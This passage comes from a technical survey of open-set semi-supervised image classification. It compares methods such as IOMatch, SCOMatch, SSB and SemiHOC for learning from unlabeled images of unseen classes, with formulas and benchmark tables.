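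The only figures for CaliMatch with fewer labels come from *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers*, which proposes a competing method. Its experiment labels all ten CIFAR-10 classes and adds outliers from ten ImageNet classes to a pool in which some classes are much more common than others. CaliMatch scored 51.3 ± 10.7% with 10 labels per class and 67.8 ± 0.2% with 25. The competing method's base model, without its additions, scored 64.5% and 74.4%. These results suggest that calibration does not prevent the losses that filtering causes when labels are scarce, but the unbalanced pool could account for some of the difference. A fairer test would run FixMatch, OpenMatch and CaliMatch on a balanced pool with 4 and 25 labels per class, and count the validation images toward the label budget.

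## What label can an unseen-class example be given?

If an animal classifier's unlabeled data includes an image of a truck, a method can add a label that fits the image instead of excluding it from training. The label can be "none of these", a broader category such as "vehicle", or "truck" itself. The network could learn more from more specific labels, but they require information that the labeled images don't contain.

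### One extra class for all outliers

Li and colleagues designed IOMatch to learn from the whole pool without first separating inliers from outliers. It adds a class, K+1, for everything outside the K labeled classes. This class has no labeled images, so IOMatch calculates a target for each unlabeled image from two sets of predictions. The softmax classifier gives p_k, the probability of class k if the image belongs to one of the labeled classes. A one-vs-all detector like OpenMatch's gives q_k, the probability that the image belongs to class k rather than anything else.

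The product p_k·q_k estimates the probability of class k while allowing for outliers. The p_k add up to 1 and no q_k exceeds 1, so the K products add up to at most 1. IOMatch gives the remainder to the extra class:

$$t_k = p_k\,q_k \;\;(k \le K), \qquad t_{K+1} = 1-\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j\,q_j = \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j\,(1-q_j)$$

Suppose the only known classes are horse and deer, and the image shows a truck. The softmax classifier gives 0.9 for horse and 0.1 for deer, while the horse and deer detectors give 0.2 and 0.1. The target is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for horse, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for deer, and the remaining 0.81 for the extra class.

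A third classifier, with K+1 outputs, learns to predict this target from a strongly altered copy of the image. IOMatch decides which classifiers train on an image as follows:

- The (K+1)-way classifier trains on it if the largest entry in the target is above 0.5.
- The ordinary K-way classifier trains on it if its top probability is above 0.95 and the entry for the extra class is below 0.5.

IOMatch never discards a likely outlier, because any image with more than 0.5 on the extra class meets the condition for the (K+1)-way classifier. It leaves an image out of both losses only when no entry exceeds 0.5, as in (0.45, 0.45, 0.10).

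These rules also allow a wrongly rejected inlier to be accepted later. Suppose an image of a horse gets softmax probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 but detector outputs of 0.4 and 0.1. Its target is about 0.39 for horse and 0.61 for the extra class, so the K-way classifier doesn't train on it yet. The (K+1)-way classifier still trains on it with a target that is partly "horse", so the shared encoder keeps learning from the image. If the horse detector's output later rises to 0.6, the extra class falls to about 0.42 and the K-way classifier can use the image too.

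This doesn't guarantee that the horse returns, because most of its target was wrong. But the (K+1)-way classifier never produces targets, so its mistakes can affect later targets only through the layers it shares with the other classifiers. IOMatch also omits OpenMatch's entropy loss, which would make such rejections more confident.

### Results with few and many labels

The table compares IOMatch's closed-set accuracy, in percent, with the best of the 13 methods that Li and colleagues re-ran. CoMatch and SimMatch are semi-supervised methods that also learn from similarities between images and have no mechanism for handling outliers.

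| Known / unseen classes | Labels per class | IOMatch | Best other method | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 4 | 89.68 ± 2.04 | 86.08 ± 1.08 (CoMatch) | +3.60 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 25 | 93.87 ± 0.16 | 92.94 ± 0.80 (FixMatch) | +0.93 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 / 80 | 4 | 53.73 ± 2.12 | 46.27 ± 0.64 (FixMatch) | +7.46 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 / 80 | 25 | 67.28 ± 1.10 | 67.23 ± 1.13 (SimMatch) | +0.05 |
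| CIFAR-100, 50 / 50 | 4 | 56.31 ± 2.29 | 51.53 ± 2.02 (SimMatch) | +4.78 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 / 50 | 25 | 69.77 ± 0.58 | 69.71 ± 1.44 (SimMatch) | +0.06 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 4 | 50.83 ± 0.99 | 50.32 ± 2.57 (SimMatch) | +0.51 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 25 | 64.75 ± 0.52 | 65.68 ± 1.43 (SimMatch) | −0.93 |

With 4 labels per class, IOMatch is clearly ahead when outliers make up 40% or more of the pool. With 25 labels per class, its lead is under a point, and SimMatch is ahead when there are few outliers. IOMatch's advantage is much larger in balanced accuracy, which also counts outliers. On that measure, it beat every older open-set method in all eight tasks, by 3 to 29 points. On CIFAR-10 with 4 labels per class, it reached 75.1%, compared with 50.6% for the next best method.

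Most of IOMatch's advantage over FixMatch with few labels probably has little to do with outliers. Li and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-100 with 50 known classes and 4 labels per class. When the unlabeled data contained no outliers, IOMatch scored 55.9% and FixMatch 45.6%, a gap of 10 points. With outliers, the gap was 12 points. Li and colleagues explain that IOMatch can learn from low-confidence inliers, which FixMatch ignores. On CIFAR-100, IOMatch also rescales its predictions so that no class gets far more than its share of them. FixMatch doesn't do this, which may account for some of the gap.

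With 25 labels per class, outliers lowered IOMatch's accuracy from 73.3% to 69.8% and FixMatch's from 72.7% to 68.9%, so IOMatch's extra class barely reduced the harm in that setting.

Li and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Adding only the detector to the K-way classifier helped somewhat by making the pseudo-labels more accurate. The largest gain came from training the (K+1)-way classifier on the combined targets. They place the detector and the (K+1)-way classifier behind a small extra network so that these two don't use the same features as the K-way classifier. Removing this network lowered accuracy on the 50-class task by about 2.2 points with 4 labels and 0.8 with 25.

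Performance was less sensitive to the cutoffs. It remained fairly good even with the 0.95 threshold set to 0, because the extra-class probability still filtered the pseudo-labels. The threshold for the (K+1)-way classifier had to stay at 0.75 or below, since a higher one excludes most of the uncertain outliers.

### Choosing examples for the extra class

IOMatch's targets depend on detectors that learn only from labeled inliers. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *SCOMatch*, argue that such detectors overfit when labels are scarce, and that self-training can't correct a boundary it starts from. In ordinary semi-supervised learning every class has some labeled examples from the beginning, so they try to give the outlier class examples of its own. SCOMatch uses a single classifier with K+1 outputs, and each training step works as follows:

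1. It scores each unlabeled image in the batch by the highest probability for any of the K known classes.
2. It adds the few lowest-scoring images to a short queue, labels them K+1 and drops the oldest images from the queue.
3. It trains on a batch of labeled images and an equal number of images drawn at random from the queue.
4. It pseudo-labels the unlabeled images using all K+1 classes, and also trains the K known-class outputs on pseudo-labels of their own.

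If four unlabeled images have top known-class probabilities of 0.97, 0.62, 0.35 and 0.08, the image with 0.08 goes into the queue first. An image of an odd-looking horse may enter by mistake, but newer images soon replace it.

SCOMatch doesn't fully avoid the problem it was designed to solve. At the start, the only reliable labels are those of the inliers, so the first images in the queue depend on what the network has learned from those inliers. The method also adds images to the queue at every step, even if the pool contains no outliers.

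Its threshold for the extra class has a similar weakness. If n_out unlabeled images pass the normal threshold as outliers and n_in pass it as inliers, the threshold becomes

$$\tau_{\text{out}} = \tau\cdot\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}$$

with an upper limit of τ and a fixed lower limit. With τ = 0.95, 8,000 confident outliers and 20,000 confident inliers, the formula gives 0.38. The rule treats a small number of confident outliers as a sign that the class is hard to learn, although outliers may simply be rare. By this formula, it becomes easier to call an image an outlier when the pool contains few of them.

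### Do all outliers belong in one class?

Trucks, ships and airplanes have little in common except that they aren't animals. Training a network to give them all one label may pull them together in the feature space, even though they form no natural cluster. A new kind of outlier, such as a house number, need not lie near that artificial cluster. In *Let the Void Be Void*, Choi, Park and colleagues make this objection to both IOMatch and SCOMatch, and argue that an extra class makes a model overconfident about the kinds of outlier it has trained on.

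Wang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that the task doesn't require telling outliers apart and that learning to do so could use capacity the network needs for the known classes. Their argument concerns accuracy on inliers, while Choi and colleagues are mainly concerned with recognizing new outliers, so both could be right.

Choi and colleagues propose SkipAlign, which gives uncertain images no target at all. For each known class it keeps a prototype, the average of that class's features. If s_j is the cosine similarity between an unlabeled image and prototype j, the loss is

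$$\ell = -\Phi\,\frac{s_{\hat k}}{T} + \ln\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/T}$$

Here k̂ is the predicted class and T is a constant. Φ is 1 if the classifier and a one-vs-all detector are both confident that the image belongs to class k̂, and 0 otherwise. When Φ is 1, the loss pulls the image towards the prototype of class k̂. When Φ is 0, only the sum remains. Lowering it pushes the image away from the prototypes, most strongly from the nearest, so a truck and a ship can end up in quite different places.

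The table gives closed-set accuracy and AUROC, both in percent, from their experiments. AUROC is an average over training outliers and several sets of new outliers.

| Known / unseen classes | Labels per class | Accuracy, IOMatch | Accuracy, SCOMatch | Accuracy, SkipAlign | AUROC, IOMatch | AUROC, SCOMatch | AUROC, SkipAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 25 | 93.2 | 92.1 | 92.0 | 83.7 | 72.0 | 94.9 |
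| CIFAR-100, 55 / 45 | 25 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 71.6 | 73.6 | 62.2 | 82.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 25 | 64.5 | 64.1 | 67.2 | 70.0 | 65.2 | 80.1 |
| ImageNet-30, 20 / 10 | 65 | 84.5 | 87.6 | 92.8 | 71.4 | 61.4 | 90.7 |

On the CIFAR tasks, the extra class reduces accuracy little or not at all, but the two methods that use it are much worse at detecting outliers. On TinyImageNet, SCOMatch's AUROC was 45.8%, which is below chance. Its accuracy of 51.3% was also the lowest of the five methods tested, although Wang and colleagues had reported a 13.4% improvement over earlier methods on that dataset.

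These results fit the objection, but the methods differ in too many other ways to isolate the extra class as the cause. For instance, SkipAlign's detector also trains on confident outliers as negative examples. The extra class is a more plausible cause given that Fan and colleagues' method, which also has no catch-all class, had a higher AUROC than SCOMatch in all eight settings tested and than IOMatch in seven of them.

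One of Li and colleagues' own tests provides contrary evidence. When they added house numbers, scene photographs and noise to IOMatch's CIFAR-10 test set, balanced accuracy with 4 labels per class rose from 75.1% to 77.8%. If the model and the inlier images were unchanged, recall on the known classes was the same in both tests, and the whole gain came from the extra class. That class is only one of seven in the average, so its recall must then have risen by about 19 points (7 × 2.7). IOMatch was therefore better at rejecting these very dissimilar images than the vehicles it had trained on. On the 50-class CIFAR-100 task, however, balanced accuracy fell slightly.

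### A shared place for uncertain images

*Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* also treats all outliers alike, but it moves the images with the least evidence for any known class to one place in the feature space instead of training a classifier to recognize them as a class. The method first spreads the prototypes of the known classes evenly around their average, called the hub. With three classes, the prototypes would ideally lie 120 degrees apart around the hub.

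A separate output gives a non-negative amount of evidence, e_k, for each class. The uncertainty of an image is

$$u = \frac{K}{K+\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k}$$

With six animal classes, the uncertainty u is 1 when there is no evidence, 0.5 when the evidence totals 6 and 0.1 when it totals 54. In every batch, the method excludes the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty from pseudo-labeling and adds their average squared distance from the hub to the loss.

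The hub is far from every prototype, so an image near it should have little evidence for any class. The paper proves a version of this. If the selected images all have an uncertainty of at least u_min, and L is a limit on how fast the evidence can change with distance, then within a radius r of the hub

$$e_k \le K\Big(\frac{1}{u_{\min}}-1\Big) + L\big(r+\sqrt{\ell_{\text{hub}}}\big)$$

where ℓ_hub is the average squared distance of the selected images from the hub. With ten classes and u_min = 0.8, the first part is 2.5. The bound is useful only if L is small, and it doesn't guarantee that outliers reach the hub or that difficult inliers stay away from it.

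Two experiments test whether outliers from many classes can share one hub. The first varied the number of unseen classes on CIFAR-100 between 10 and 50 while keeping the total number of outliers fixed, and accuracy stayed fairly stable. The second instead sorted the selected outliers into separate clusters using K-means, given the true number of unseen classes. On CIFAR-10, the single hub did better than the clusters by 0.5, 4.8 and 1.2 points with 4, 10 and 25 labels per class.

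This supports Wang and colleagues' view that separating outliers from one another does little for closed-set accuracy. It isn't evidence against Choi and colleagues' view, because neither experiment measured how well the model detects new outliers.

The same work addresses imbalanced pools, where some known classes are rare. It gives larger weights to pseudo-labeled images from classes whose labeled images poorly represent the rest of the class, and these tend to be the rare classes. The table gives accuracy in percent with 10 labels per class and outliers from other datasets. FreeMatch adjusts its threshold during training but does not handle outliers.

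| Dataset | FreeMatch | IOMatch | SCOMatch | Hub method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.45 ± 6.47 | 67.33 ± 5.06 | 63.41 ± 6.06 | 71.55 ± 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32.56 ± 1.62 | 38.90 ± 1.50 | 30.57 ± 2.90 | 42.65 ± 1.54 |
| Food-101 | 19.64 ± 0.34 | 7.62 ± 0.37 | 13.14 ± 2.65 | 19.82 ± 0.20 |
| ImageNet-100 | 27.39 ± 0.45 | 9.04 ± 6.76 | 17.36 ± 2.36 | 27.52 ± 0.30 |

On Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and ImageNet-100, both methods with an extra class did far worse than FreeMatch. One possible reason is that a detector flags images from rare known classes as outliers, so they end up in the extra class. But the CIFAR-100 pool is imbalanced too, and IOMatch beat FreeMatch there, so imbalance can't be the only cause.

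The hub method ties with FreeMatch on the two harder datasets. Its lead over IOMatch was statistically significant in seven of ten comparisons, but its lead over FixMatch was significant in only three and its lead over FreeMatch in only two.

The method's treatment of outliers accounts for a small part of its gains. On CIFAR-10 with 4 labels per class, the full method raised accuracy from 38.2% to 56.9%. Selecting uncertain images and moving them to the hub contributed 2.6 of those 18.7 points. The rest came from the weighting and the arrangement of the known classes. On CIFAR-100, the treatment of outliers added less than a point at every label count.

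### A broader category from a known hierarchy

A class hierarchy includes labels that are broader than "sparrow" but more specific than "none of these". Wallin and colleagues assume a known tree whose leaves are the labeled classes and whose internal nodes are broader categories, such as "bird". The correct label for an unseen kind of bird is the most specific category in the tree that contains it.

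Ordinary pseudo-labeling works badly for these broader labels. Wallin and colleagues found that when a model predicted an internal node, its confidence had no clear relation to its accuracy. The mistakes were often mild, though, and in 59% of these predictions the model chose the correct node or a broader one above it.

SemiHOC uses labels that mean "this category or anything below it". It adds up the probabilities of a node and all its descendants, and assigns the label if the total exceeds 0.95. Suppose the tree contains sparrows and finches under "bird", and an image shows a robin, which has no class of its own. The model gives 0.40 to sparrow, 0.25 to finch, 0.32 to "some other bird" and 0.03 to the rest of the tree. No single probability exceeds 0.95, but the total for the bird subtree is 0.97, so SemiHOC labels the image "bird", which is correct whether it shows a sparrow, a finch or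 a robin.

SemiHOC has a separate classifier for each depth of the tree, and a label trains only the classifiers down to its own depth. A robin labeled "bird" therefore doesn't train the classifier that separates sparrows from finches. The labels come from a teacher model whose weights are a running average of the weights of the model being trained.

The feedback loop also gives outliers increasingly specific labels as training continues, until the robin is labeled "sparrow". In SemiHOC's experiments, images mostly received correct labels early and wrong ones in a later wave. SemiHOC therefore closes a node to new images once the rate of new assignments has peaked for the first time and then fallen below 1% of that peak. If 300 images were first labeled "sparrow" in the peak epoch, the node would close once fewer than 3 were added per epoch. A robin that would first be labeled "sparrow" after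 that keeps the label "bird" instead. Without this rule, the labels of outliers became less accurate and the model's performance declined later in training.

Wallin and colleagues tested SemiHOC on iNaturalist19 (species photographs), 500,000 photographs of about 1,500 kinds of bird, and a hierarchical version of ImageNet. They measured the number of steps in the tree between the predicted and correct nodes, averaged so that common classes don't dominate. The table gives this distance for outliers; lower is better. The FixMatch-style method applies thresholded pseudo-labeling separately at each depth.

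| Dataset | Labels per class | Labels only | FixMatch-style | SemiHOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist19 | 10 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| iNaturalist19 | 50 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Birds | 10 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 0.82 |
| Birds | 50 | 0.85 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet hierarchy | 10 | 1.88 | 2.36 | 1.79 |
| ImageNet hierarchy | 50 | 1.65 | 1.70 | 1.55 |

In every row, SemiHOC placed outliers more accurately than training on labels alone did. FixMatch-style pseudo-labels made their placement worse. With 10 labels per class, SemiHOC's distance for inliers was within 0.01 of the labels-only result on all three datasets, so the improvement comes from the outliers.

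On iNaturalist19, SemiHOC with 20 labels per class had an average distance of 0.69 over inliers and outliers, slightly better than the 0.71 of a model trained on every inlier label. On the other two datasets, SemiHOC was still slightly worse than the fully labeled model even with 50 labels per class. Perfect subtree labels would have lowered the iNaturalist19 average to 0.48, so better labeling could still reduce the distance considerably.

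The method depends on a hierarchy that reflects visible similarities, because a category such as "things found in a kitchen" would be hard to learn from images. An object from outside the tree can only go to the root, where its label is no more informative than IOMatch's extra class. All the models used features from DINOv2, a large network pretrained without labels, so the results don't show how well the method would work from random weights. The same unseen classes appeared in training and testing, so the distances don't show how well the method handles outliers from new classes.

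### New classes with names

Most open-world methods number the groups they discover but don't name them. Wallin and colleagues point out that these methods typically assume a known number of new classes or classes of equal size, and neither assumption holds for an unchecked pool of unlabeled data.

Grouping also makes accuracy hard to interpret. Researchers usually score the groups with Hungarian matching, which pairs them with the true classes in whatever way gives the highest accuracy. If a model called every truck a ship and every ship a truck, its accuracy on those images would be 0% before matching and 100% after. Matching also requires true labels for the test images, including those from the new classes. *SECOS* argues that grouping methods perform clustering, not classification.

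SECOS instead gives images names from a list of candidates. It uses CLIP, a network that learned from images with captions to place matching pictures and text close together. The method has three parts:

1. A large language model writes descriptions of every class on the list. A frozen CLIP teacher compares each unlabeled image with these descriptions and gives it the closest class. For every new class, SECOS keeps the most confident half of the images, which in the test set-up yields about as many pseudo-labeled images as labeled ones.
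2. In each batch, SECOS finds the most likely classes for each image, and also the classes for which that image is among the strongest candidates in the batch. It uses the image only if exactly one class appears in both sets. A truck with the sets {truck, bus} and {truck, train} gets the label "truck".
3. A smaller CLIP model trains on the labeled images and on both kinds of pseudo-labeled image. Only small added modules and a final projection change, while the rest of the network stays fixed.

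The experiments cover seven datasets, and the table gives accuracy in percent for five of them. SECOS treats half of each dataset's classes as known and labels half of the training images in those classes. On CIFAR-100 that comes to about 250 labels per known class, many times more than in the IOMatch experiments. The rival methods' scores use Hungarian matching, whereas a SECOS prediction counts as correct only if it gives the right class name.

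| Dataset | SECOS, known classes | SECOS, new classes | SECOS, all | Best rival, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.9 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.1 | 82.6 | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| ImageNet-100 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
| Birds (CUB) | 82.0 | 75.1 | 78.6 | 76.6 |
| Pets | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.4 | 95.5 |

On CIFAR-100, the same model trained only on the labeled images scored 90.0% on known classes and 14.4% on new ones. The pseudo-labels raised the score on new classes to 82.6% but lowered the score on known classes to 87.1%. On CUB, they improved both scores.

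The names come from CLIP, so accuracy on a new class depends on whether CLIP's training covered it. When SECOS used copies of the smaller CLIP model instead of the separate teacher, overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points on average across four datasets, but that version still relies on CLIP's knowledge. Comparing SECOS's accuracy with the untrained teacher's on the same list of names would show how much the extra training adds.

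SECOS also assumes that every unlabeled image belongs to a class on the list, so someone must know in advance that the pool contains trucks, even if nobody has labeled one. If the pool also contains tractors but the list doesn't include them, any class name assigned to a tractor will be wrong.

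## Can unseen-class examples improve the classifier?

Some experiments suggest that unseen-class examples can improve the classifier. When Fan and colleagues compared three filters, a classifier trained on every confident pseudo-label beat one trained on images that a tuned outlier detector had accepted, although both used about the same share of inliers. They built their method, Simple but Strong Baseline (SSB), on this finding. Its classifier trains as in FixMatch, so if it confidently labels a truck as a horse, it uses that image as a training example of a horse.

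### Removing only the outliers

Fan and colleagues ran an oracle test to find out whether unseen-class images, such as trucks, were themselves helping the classifier. They used the true classes of the unlabeled images, which a real user would not have, to remove the pseudo-labeled outliers from the classifier's training. On CIFAR-10, with six animal classes and 25 labels per class, this perfect filter lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, from 91.65% to 88.28%.

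They attribute this to many outliers resembling the class they are assigned to, so that they work like extra, naturally altered examples of that class. On CIFAR-100, for instance, the outliers most confidently labeled "sea" were pictures of other things with the sea in the background. Training on these mislabeled images still exposes the network to more varied seas.

This explanation is plausible for seas, but the examples are a handful of the most confident outliers from CIFAR-100. The oracle test used CIFAR-10, where the classes are animals and the outliers are vehicles, and a truck is a poor training example of a horse. Alternatively, the label may hardly matter. The network may learn something useful from FixMatch's consistency training on trucks as well as on horses. The oracle test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

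It also used only one data split. On the same task, Fan and colleagues varied the confidence threshold and got accuracies of 90.28% at 0.97, 91.65% at 0.95, 92.28% at 0.85, 90.52% at 0.75 and 92.35% at 0.5. These accuracies show no clear trend, so much of the 2-point spread is probably chance. The 3.4-point drop is larger, but not by enough to be conclusive without more splits.

SSB was about as accurate as plain FixMatch, which also trains on confident outliers. Over three seeds on this task, SSB scored 91.74% and FixMatch 91.94%. In six other settings, SSB led by 0.4 to 1.5 points. But when Kong and colleagues re-ran both methods in 2025, using a single codebase and three seeds, SSB trailed FixMatch in 10 of 11 settings. On CIFAR-10, SSB scored 90.6% and FixMatch 92.4% with 25 labels per class; with 5 labels per class, they scored 76.3% and 85.6%. Both methods train on outliers, so these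 results aren't evidence against doing so. SSB's additional parts may reduce accuracy when labels are scarce. Kong and colleagues did not repeat the oracle test.

### Keeping the classifier's mistakes away from the detector

SSB's main advantage over FixMatch is in detecting outliers. Its detector is a set of one-vs-all classifiers like OpenMatch's. The detector shares an encoder with the classifier, so a truck pseudo-labeled "horse" can end up among real horses in the features the detector uses.

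SSB therefore gives each part its own projection head, a small network of two layers that transforms the encoder's features. If f is the encoder, h_c and h_d are the two heads, and g_c and g_d are the final layers of the classifier and the detector, the outputs are

$$\text{class scores} = g_c\big(h_c(f(x))\big), \qquad \text{inlier scores} = g_d\big(h_d(f(x))\big)$$

The classifier's head can place the truck next to the horses while the detector's head keeps it away from them. Fan and colleagues compared this design with one that has no heads and one where the classifier and detector share a head. The figures are percentages from the same data split as the oracle test.

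| Projection head | Trains on all confident pseudo-labels | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 78.05 | 89.67 |
| Shared | No | 76.75 | 91.92 |
| Separate | No | 78.47 | 90.92 |
| None | Yes | 90.28 | 63.46 |
| Shared | Yes | 90.93 | 63.87 |
| Separate | Yes | 91.65 | 94.76 |

Separate heads keep the 12-point accuracy gain from confident pseudo-labels and avoid the 26-point AUROC loss. A shared head has almost no effect, so the improvement comes from separating the heads, not from the extra layers.

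The supplement to *SSB* reports AUROC separately for training outliers and new outliers. Without separate heads, AUROC was 82.81% for new outliers but only 44.11% for training outliers. The second figure is below chance, meaning the detector tended to score vehicles as more likely inliers than animals. This fits the explanation, since the classifier had trained on the vehicles as if they were animals but had never seen the new outliers. With separate heads, AUROC was 90.35% for new outliers and 99.16% for training outliers.

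The detector also works better with less training. SSB starts training it at epoch 475 of 512, which gave an average AUROC of 94.76% on this task, compared with 87.92% when the detector trained from the beginning.

### Why "not a dog" is a safer label

A one-vs-all detector needs negative examples, and with 25 labels per class it has few. SSB finds more in the unlabeled pool by a procedure called pseudo-negative mining. For each unlabeled image u, it collects the classes whose detectors give a probability below θ = 0.01, and trains those detectors to reject a strongly altered copy of the image:

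$$\ell(u) = -\frac{1}{|N(u)|}\sum_{k\in N(u)} \ln\big(1-p_k(\mathcal{A}(u))\big), \qquad N(u)=\{k : p_k(u)<\theta\}$$

Suppose the detectors give a truck scores of 0.20 for horse, 0.03 for deer, and less than 0.01 for bird, cat, dog and frog. The truck becomes a negative example for the last four detectors, and the loss leaves out the horse and deer detectors. All four negative labels are correct, whereas the pseudo-label "horse" would have been wrong.

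The negative label "not class k" is wrong only when the image belongs to class k, so it is always right for an outlier. With six equally common animals and π = 0.4, a random positive label is correct for 0.6 × 1/6, or 10%, of the images, so a random negative label is correct for 90%. Using negative labels only for classes with predicted probabilities below 0.01 should raise that figure. However, a negative label contains much less information than a positive one, because a truck, a horse and a house are all "not a dog".

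On CIFAR-10 with 25 labels per class, mining raised AUROC for training outliers from 89.78% to 99.16% but barely changed it for new outliers, from 90.27% to 90.35%. When Fan and colleagues used weakly altered copies in the loss instead of strongly altered ones, AUROC for new outliers dropped to 77.80%, well below the score without mining.

The published pseudocode for SSB reverses the inequality in the equation, so the equation is the version to implement. The pseudocode's condition, p_k above θ, would train a detector to reject the images it scores as most likely to belong to its class.

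The detector still detects outliers from its training data much better than new ones. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over three seeds. FixMatch has no detector, so its AUROC is computed from the top softmax probability.

| Known / unseen classes | Labels per class | SSB, training outliers | SSB, new outliers | FixMatch, training outliers | FixMatch, new outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
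| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 25 | 99.35 | 92.37 | 37.37 | 87.80 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 50 | 99.63 | 95.67 | 39.41 | 88.12 |
| CIFAR-100, 55 / 45 | 25 | 89.39 | 76.44 | 54.48 | 73.15 |
| CIFAR-100, 55 / 45 | 50 | 90.62 | 81.16 | 55.77 | 76.28 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 25 | 90.25 | 73.18 | 41.43 | 71.37 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 50 | 85.29 | 76.34 | 44.33 | 71.77 |
| ImageNet-30, 20 / 10 | 65 | 83.84 | 81.77 | 65.09 | 86.11 |

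SSB beats FixMatch by 19 to 62 points on training outliers. On new outliers its lead is at most 8 points, and on ImageNet-30 it is 4 points behind. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the detector overfits, and they expect it to confuse rare known classes with outliers.

### Soft labels from contrastive features

SSB's classifier learns from a truck by calling it a horse. Park, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *OpenCoS*, instead give likely outliers a soft label, which spreads probability over the known classes according to how similar the image is to each. Their method works as follows:

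1. It pretrains the network on all the images with SimCLR's contrastive task of matching altered copies, which needs no labels.
2. It computes a prototype of each class from the labeled images.
3. It treats an unlabeled image as an outlier if its similarity to the nearest prototype is more than two standard deviations below the average for labeled images.
4. It trains a standard semi-supervised method on the likely inliers and gives the most confident of them fixed pseudo-labels.
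5. It trains the same network on the likely outliers with soft labels, using separate batch normalization layers so that they don't disturb the inliers' averages.

If sim_c is the cosine similarity between an image and the prototype of class c, the soft label is

$$q_c = \frac{e^{\text{sim}_c/T}}{\sum_{i} e^{\text{sim}_i/T}}$$

with T = 0.1. In one example, a gazelle got 78% for deer and 17% for horse, while a pizza got about 10% for each of the ten classes. With so low a temperature, a difference of only 0.15 in similarity is enough to give deer more than four times the weight of horse.

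The main comparison used CIFAR-10 with 4 labels per class and an unlabeled pool in which 80% of the images came from TinyImageNet. OpenCoS raised the accuracy of ReMixMatch, a successor to MixMatch, from 28.5% to 69.4%, while OpenMatch reached 62.7%. All three started from SimCLR features. A linear classifier trained on those features with only the 40 labels reached 58.2%, so OpenCoS's later steps added 11 points to the best simple use of the pretraining, much less than the 41-point gain over ReMixMatch.

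Most of ReMixMatch's improvement came from discarding likely outliers. With house numbers as outliers and one fixed set of labels, this raised accuracy from 22.5% to 50.9%, a gain of about 28 points. Learning from the outliers added about 6 more, with soft labels raising accuracy to 55.3% and separate batch normalization to 56.7%. The fixed pseudo-labels for confident inliers raised it to 58.0%.

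Another experiment shows that the soft labels do contain useful information. Park and colleagues trained a new network only on outliers and their soft labels, with no images from the known classes. When the outliers were CIFAR-10's vehicles, the network classified 39.8% of the animals correctly, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Soft labels may also mean that the detector's mistakes do less harm. At its default cutoff, the detector accepted only 64% of the inliers on this task, but a rejected dog presumably gets a soft label that is mostly "dog".

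Park and colleagues also measured the outliers' effect by training with and without them while keeping the inliers the same. The table gives accuracy in percent with 4 labels per class. "Linear" is the linear classifier on SimCLR features, and ReMixMatch starts from the same features.

| Known classes | Outliers | Linear, without | Linear, with | ReMixMatch, without | ReMixMatch, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
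| CIFAR-10 animals | Vehicles | 64.30 ± 6.50 | 65.58 ± 3.51 | 54.04 ± 7.05 | 47.61 ± 6.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 55.27 ± 2.99 | 56.89 ± 3.19 | 28.15 ± 0.72 | 24.56 ± 3.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 55.27 ± 2.99 | 58.20 ± 0.88 | 28.15 ± 0.72 | 28.51 ± 5.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 25.17 ± 1.08 | 22.86 ± 0.17 | 16.55 ± 3.04 | 9.36 ± 1.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 25.17 ± 1.08 | 27.93 ± 0.67 | 16.55 ± 3.04 | 22.33 ± 1.10 |

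The differences on CIFAR-10 are mostly within the spread between runs. On CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet images helped both methods and house-number images harmed both. The TinyImageNet result may overstate the benefit of unseen-class examples, because TinyImageNet includes lions and elephants, which are also CIFAR-100 classes. Some of the supposed outliers are therefore unlabeled inliers.

### Rotation as a pretext task

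*Trash to Treasure* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2021) also learns features from the whole pool but keeps outliers out of the classifier's own training. It uses a pretext task, an artificial exercise whose answers need no human labeling. The method rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to predict the angle. A truck is as useful for this as a horse, since the network has to recognize parts such as wheels or legs and their usual orientation.

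After 50,000 steps of this warm-up, the method starts filtering the pool by cross-modal matching. An extra branch takes an image and a class label and outputs a score s(x, y) for whether they belong together. Its loss on a labeled image is

$$\ell = -\ln s(x,y) - \ln\big(1-s(x,y_{\text{hard}})\big) - \ln\big(1-s(x,y_{\text{rand}})\big)$$

For a labeled horse, y is "horse", y_hard is the wrong class to which the classifier gives the highest probability, perhaps "deer", and y_rand is another wrong class chosen at random. The branch scores each unlabeled image together with its pseudo-label, and Otsu's method sets the cutoff. Because the score depends on both the image and the label, the branch can reject a truck labeled "horse" as well as a real deer labeled "horse".

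Huang and colleagues built this method on UDA, which trains a network to give the same probabilities for an image and a strongly altered copy. They tested the method's components with TinyImageNet images as outliers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 25 labels per class | CIFAR-100, 50 classes, 50 labels per class |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 39.66 | 53.18 |
| Labels and rotation | 75.69 | 59.82 |
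| UDA | 88.83 | 64.78 |
| UDA and rotation | 90.69 | 70.10 |
| UDA, rotation and a confidence filter | 90.81 | 71.16 |
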